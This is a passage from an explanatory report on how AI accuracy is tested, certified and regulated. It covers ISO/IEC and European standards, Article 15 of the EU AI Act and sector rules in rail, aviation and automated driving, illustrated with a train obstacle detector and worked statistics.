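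For the train detector under its original profile, the old upper confidence limit of 0.96% is only about 0.04 percentage points below the 1% limit. If about 7,200 randomly drawn approaches show no difference between the versions, the tester can be 95% confident that they differ in less than 0.04% of approaches. The tester can then keep the old figure, but the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, because either of the two confidence limits could be wrong. If the outputs differ, people need to label those approaches to find out whether the new version misses more.

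A change to the cameras requires a new test on the track, because recordings from the old cameras cannot show what the new ones would have captured. Changing only the alarm threshold also changes the miss rate, but the tester can recalculate it from old results if the laboratory stored the detector's scores.

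## What standards and certifiers require

A maker who has retested the train detector after an update still has to persuade an authority or a buyer that the result is good enough. Standards help by specifying in advance what to measure and how. Few set a minimum result, so a maker could fully comply with most AI standards even if its detector misses 5% of obstacles.

| What the standard fixes | For the train detector | Examples for AI |
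|---|---|---|
| A metric | How to calculate the miss rate | ISO/IEC 4213 (classification and similar tasks), prEN 18281 (computer vision), ISO/IEC 23282 (language) |
| A test method | How to choose and run the approaches | ISO/IEC 24029 series (robustness), ISO/IEC 42119 series (testing) |
| A performance threshold | At most 1% of obstacles missed | None for AI in general |
| A management process | Who approves a release and who investigates a missed obstacle | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 |

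Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, counts 44 published AI standards from the joint committee of ISO and IEC, with 48 more under development. The European committee had published 18 and was working on 35. None of the main standards on the sheet has a title that suggests a minimum level of performance.

The management standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 date from 2023 and 2026, but the measurement standards prEN 18281, ISO/IEC 23282 and the new edition of ISO/IEC 4213 were still in development in July. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213 covers only classification, and the new one adds regression, clustering and recommendation.

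### Certifying an organisation or a product

To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor checks whether it sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects mistakes. The auditor could properly certify a company whose detector misses 5% of obstacles, as long as the company follows its own procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits.

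A product certificate covers one version of one system, which somebody has to test. TÜV Austria's catalogue, for example, requires a minimum performance and an independent sample. Portail Qualité lists two documents that could make such schemes more alike, ISO/IEC 42007 and prEN 18285, but both were unfinished in July. The European committee has published a report on AI conformity assessment, which iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* describes as an analysis of gaps and of the particular difficulties AI poses for assessors.

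Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, to check that a laboratory is competent to run particular tests. The laboratory has to evaluate its measurement uncertainty and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation does not show that the detectors a laboratory tests work well, and the laboratory should report poor results when it finds them.

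In the EU, the AI Act leaves much of the checking to the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes a quality management system and a conformity assessment that work together. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and promotion, the provider assesses its own system, and the result is what ISO/IEC calls a declaration rather than a certificate.

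Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and some products whose own safety laws already require an outside check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows only bodies designated under the Act to make these assessments, and only for the types of system in their designation. The Commission is responsible for systems that need an outside assessment and fall under its AI Office.

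### What Article 15 demands, and when

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, reprints the article in a guide for providers. A system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its environment, and withstand attacks such as adversarial examples. If it keeps learning while in use, its developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

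Article 15 does not specify a number for the appropriate level, which a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble ties to the system's purpose and the state of the art. The article also does not require a confidence interval or an operational profile, so Tester A's figure of 0.4%, which came only from clear days, counts as a declared level of accuracy.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires a technical file that describes the test data, explains why the metric suits the system, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The file must also give the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, although the annex doesn't limit how much accuracy may differ between groups. Authorities can demand the file, but buyers will usually see only the system's instructions.

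None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The new dates depend on the kind of system.

| System | How the accuracy duties reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for choosing whom to promote (Annex III) | Directly, through Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component of a lift (Annex I, Section A) | Article 15 together with the law on lifts | 2 August 2028 |
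| A safety component of an industrial robot | New requirements under the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| A safety component of a train, car or aircraft (Annex I, Section B) | The sector's own law | When that law takes them up |

The train detector belongs in the last row. Its maker will mostly deal with railway law, which should eventually contain requirements corresponding to Article 15. The classifier for cats and dogs is not a high-risk system, so the article does not apply to it.

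A provider can also keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new duties, until the design changes significantly. For a system that its maker retrains every few months, how long this exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant.

### The European standards in December 2026

Because Article 15 is vague, providers can comply more safely by following a harmonised standard. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it requests a standard from the European standards bodies, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's request for AI standards, authorities then presume that a system following the cited standard meets the requirements it covers.

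The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared by then and the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and its harmonised status took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

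EN 18286 deals with the provider's quality management system under Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. A provider who follows it has an orderly process for producing a performance figure, but gets no presumption that the system is accurate enough under Article 15.

The planned standard on accuracy has moved from Part 2 to Part 4 of the prEN 18229 series. In December 2025, AESIA told providers to expect it in prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". By July, Portail Qualité listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. The Part 2 page of *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, still has the old title above an abstract about transparency. According to DIN's page for Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness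 framework*, the institute opened a separate project on accuracy on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says Part 4 is planned to cover terms, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector. Neither the title of Part 4 nor its planned scope mentions robustness.

Part 4 will probably miss the 2 December 2027 deadline for the first group of systems. The computer vision draft went out for comment on 19 March 2026 and is due to be published on 3 March 2027, and EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to harmonised status. At that pace, Part 4 would have had to go out for comment by mid-September 2026, six weeks after the German project began. The drafters may be faster, since they can presumably reuse material from the old Part 2.

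### What the computer vision draft would fix

Of these documents, the draft for computer vision, prEN 18281, is the most relevant to the train detector. The version sent out for comment, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, defines about 40 metrics, from precision and recall to measures for tracking moving objects. It requires that the computation of every quantitative metric "shall be fully reproducible".

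Details that look minor can change a score a great deal. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds, and the tester has to decide whether that box matches the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the side, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the measure is 0.6. That counts as finding the person if the threshold is 0.5, but as both a miss and a false alarm if it is 0.75.

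Two laboratories could therefore report very different miss rates from identical outputs. The draft gives 0.5 as the typical threshold. Even that may be too strict for a train, which should brake even if the box is not exactly in the right place.

Calibration scores have a similar problem. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by the system's stated confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a system is 65% confident in half of its answers and gets 85% of them right, and is 85% confident in the other half and gets 65% right. With two equal-width bins, all the answers fall into the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero. With five, the two halves fall into separate bins, and the error is 20 percentage points. The draft requires testers to state the number of bins.

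In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft says that test data "should" represent real operating conditions. The two testers of the pet classifier would have satisfied the rule on computation, since anyone could recalculate their 94% and 86% from the same photographs, and would have ignored only the recommendation on representative data. A separate draft, prEN 18284, covers datasets and may be stricter.

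One firm requirement could lead testers away from the figure an operator needs. If some classes are rarer than others, testers must use a remedy such as macro-averaging, which gives each class equal weight. Suppose people make up 90% of obstacles and trees 10%, and the detector misses 0.5% of people and 4% of trees. It misses 0.85% of all obstacles, but its macro-averaged miss rate is 2.25%. The macro-average helps reveal the weakness with trees but does not estimate what share of obstacles the detector will miss on the line, so a report needs both figures, clearly labeled.

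The draft describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that cannot on their own guarantee stable performance elsewhere. For robustness, it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which has since become the document on transparency.

### What providers can do meanwhile

AESIA wrote its non-binding guide for companies that have to prepare before the standards are ready. It advises providers to start from the system's purpose and the risks to people, choose metrics that reflect both, and record their reasons. The provider should keep the training, validation and test data separate and never use the test data to tune the system. Each result should come with a measure of uncertainty and an account of how the provider calculated it, such as the number of runs. After release, the provider should keep a record of accuracy over time and let users see it.

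The guide uses two invented products as examples, a tool that helps companies decide whom to promote and a classifier that looks for false complaints. The classifier's provider worries that the system will treat genuine complaints as false. It chooses AUROC as its metric, which covers all possible thresholds and so does not show how many genuine complaints the system would reject at the threshold in use. The provider also publishes the confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers of each kind, which does show this. A limit on wrongly rejected complaints would address the risk more directly than a limit on AUROC.

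Under the guide, test data should represent the intended use, but the provider in the same example collects equal shares of complaints from every territory to avoid bias from population size. This is a reasonable way to learn about small territories, but as with equal numbers of day and night tests, the provider then has to reweight the results to estimate the accuracy that users will see.

The provider also computes an identifier from each complaint's text to make sure no complaint is in both the training and test sets. This catches only exact copies. If someone files the same complaint twice and corrects a typo the second time, the two versions get different identifiers, so one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

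The guide lists many significance tests, including McNemar's test for comparing two models on the same cases. These tests can show that one model is better than another, but not that it is good enough. Suppose an old detector misses 30 of 1,000 approaches. A new one detects 18 of those 30 but misses three that the old one detected, so it misses 15. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time. Yet the new detector's miss rate is still 1.5%, above a limit of 1%. To support a claim that a detector meets the limit, the provider needs a confidence bound on the miss rate itself.

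American guidance has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity. NIST's AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, explains how to choose an automated benchmark test for language models that fits the evaluator's objective, run it, and analyse and report the results. Its companion, AI 800-3, supplies the separate margins for benchmark and generalised accuracy. In August, NIST released a draft of AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). Under this framework, the organisation that will use the system sets the pass mark.

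The international network's July 2026 best-practice document, which followed the joint tests of language models, is also voluntary. It could help a second laboratory reproduce a score on a language benchmark, but it does not set the score a system needs for certification.

### Aviation

Aviation has had numerical targets for decades. For large aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects failures that could destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. It allows less severe failures to happen more often. Engineers usually show that a design meets these targets by combining the failure rates of its components, which they know from tests and service records.

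Suppose a landing camera fails once in 100,000 hours, and an independent backup fails once in every 10,000 times the crew needs it. They fail together once in a billion hours. If fog causes many of the camera's failures and also affects the backup, so that the backup fails 1% of the times the crew needs it, the combined rate is one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too high. Testers can demonstrate each separate rate far more easily than a rate of one in a billion hours, but they also have to show how often the two fail together.

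For conventional aircraft software, regulators accept evidence of a disciplined process and do not ask for a failure rate. The checks are stricter where a fault would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini wanted the industry to test this practice against accident data.

Certifying a trained network also requires evidence of how often it errs, which a disciplined process does not provide. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks the applicant to define the ODD, show that the data cover and represent it, and give quantified bounds on how well performance carries over to new data. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. The aviation amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, require new aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.

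### Automated driving

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the international rules for approving vehicles. Its Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, at first only up to 60 km/h. It contains a real performance threshold. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

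$$\frac{v}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed. The first term is the time gap a car needs to lose that difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before full braking. At a difference of 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, the limit is 1.04 seconds, so the automated car must cope with any cut-in more than about 8.7 m ahead. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

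Any laboratory with a test track can check this rule, and it will mean the same thing everywhere. But it provides weak statistical evidence, because a car that fails in one cut-in out of ten has a 73% chance of passing three trials. The regulation therefore combines track tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work and driving on public roads.

ISO 34502 gives a method for choosing such scenarios. Testers use recorded traffic to find which cut-ins are reasonably foreseeable, and a model of a competent, careful driver to find which collisions are preventable. The automated car should avoid collisions that are both foreseeable and preventable. The traffic data are evidence about the ODD, and the driver model supplies the threshold. Testers exclude cut-ins that are too rare to count as foreseeable, so they need to justify the cut-off for rarity separately.

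ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera mistakes a shadow for a wall. The developer sets an acceptable accident rate and uses it to determine how much testing is enough. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, but allow manufacturers to justify other measures. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, as in the railway example.

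ISO 21448 lets the developer work back to a more common event. Suppose the acceptable rate of severe injuries from unnecessary emergency braking is $10^{-7}$ per hour. Another car is close behind in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 10% of the collisions cause a severe injury. The permitted rate of unnecessary braking is then

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.05\times0.1\times0.1}=2\times10^{-4}\ \text{per hour},$$

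or once in 5,000 hours. About 15,000 hours without such an event would support this with 95% confidence. The saving depends on the three percentages. If another car is close behind in 20% of cases, the limit becomes once in 20,000 hours and the test should have lasted 60,000.

| Rule or standard | What it fixes | Statistical evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | A duty to be accurate enough | A declared metric, with test reports in the technical file |
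| EASA rules and guidance | Failure rates by severity | Component failure rates; for machine learning, representative data and quantified bounds |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Scenarios the car must handle | Passes in track tests, with an audit and road driving |
| ISO 34502 | A way to choose scenarios | Traffic records and a model of a careful driver |
| ISO 21448 | A way to derive test targets | Enough hours or cases to support a stated rate |

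Regulators of cars and aircraft can be this specific because they know what the machine is for and have long accident records to compare it with, whereas AI in general has neither a known purpose nor a long accident record.

### Should a general standard set a threshold?

The argument for numerical thresholds in standards that apply to every sector starts from the presumption of conformity. If the accuracy standard covers only measurement and reporting, a provider could correctly measure and report 70% accuracy and still claim the presumption. Two providers could also declare quite different levels "appropriate" for the same use. A common minimum would let buyers compare products, and it would stop providers from looking for the most lenient certifier. The European Union cites the risk of divergent interpretation as a reason to have standards and guidance ready in time.

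However, the same miss rate can mean very different risks. On a railway line where a person is on the track once in 10,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of people will miss one person per million hours. On a tram route where people step in front of the vehicle ten times an hour, it will miss one every ten hours, which is 100,000 times as often. A single limit for both would either keep useful detectors off the railway or allow dangerous ones on the tram. Nessler and colleagues likewise demand that thresholds come from a risk analysis of the specific use, and according to iTeh Standards' computer vision text, a single universal metric would give misleading results.

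Fixed numerical limits also become outdated. A limit that was demanding in 2022 may be trivial now, and a standards committee needs years to revise one. If the limit applied to a public benchmark, developers would have a strong reason to train for that benchmark.

A compromise is to standardise the procedure and leave the threshold to each sector. The general standard would require a stated ODD and operational profile, a fixed version, a sampling rule, a confidence level and a decision rule agreed before the test. The railway authority would then set the 1% threshold. Results would remain largely comparable, because figures from two laboratories would mean the same thing and an operator could compare them with the limit on its own line.

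This plan is weak in sectors that have no such authority, because the provider would often end up setting the threshold. Railways, aviation and road vehicles have regulators with accident records, but the promotion tool in AESIA's guide has no regulator or accident records. A general standard could reduce this problem by requiring the provider to publish the threshold and the risk analysis behind it before testing, and to consult the people whom the system will judge.

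The procedure would also specify how many approaches to test. To support a 1% limit on the miss rate, a tester needs 230 approaches without a miss at 90% confidence, 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%. A general standard could offer these three confidence levels and let each sector choose one, much as aviation applies stricter checks to software whose failure would be more dangerous.

AESIA recommends comparing a system with trivial baselines, such as a rule that always gives the most common answer. As a minimum, a general standard could reasonably require almost any classifier to beat the best of these baselines, at a stated confidence level, on a metric that counts both false positives and false negatives. The example model in NIST's AITE programme would fail this requirement on the genetics task, where it did worse than a constant answer.
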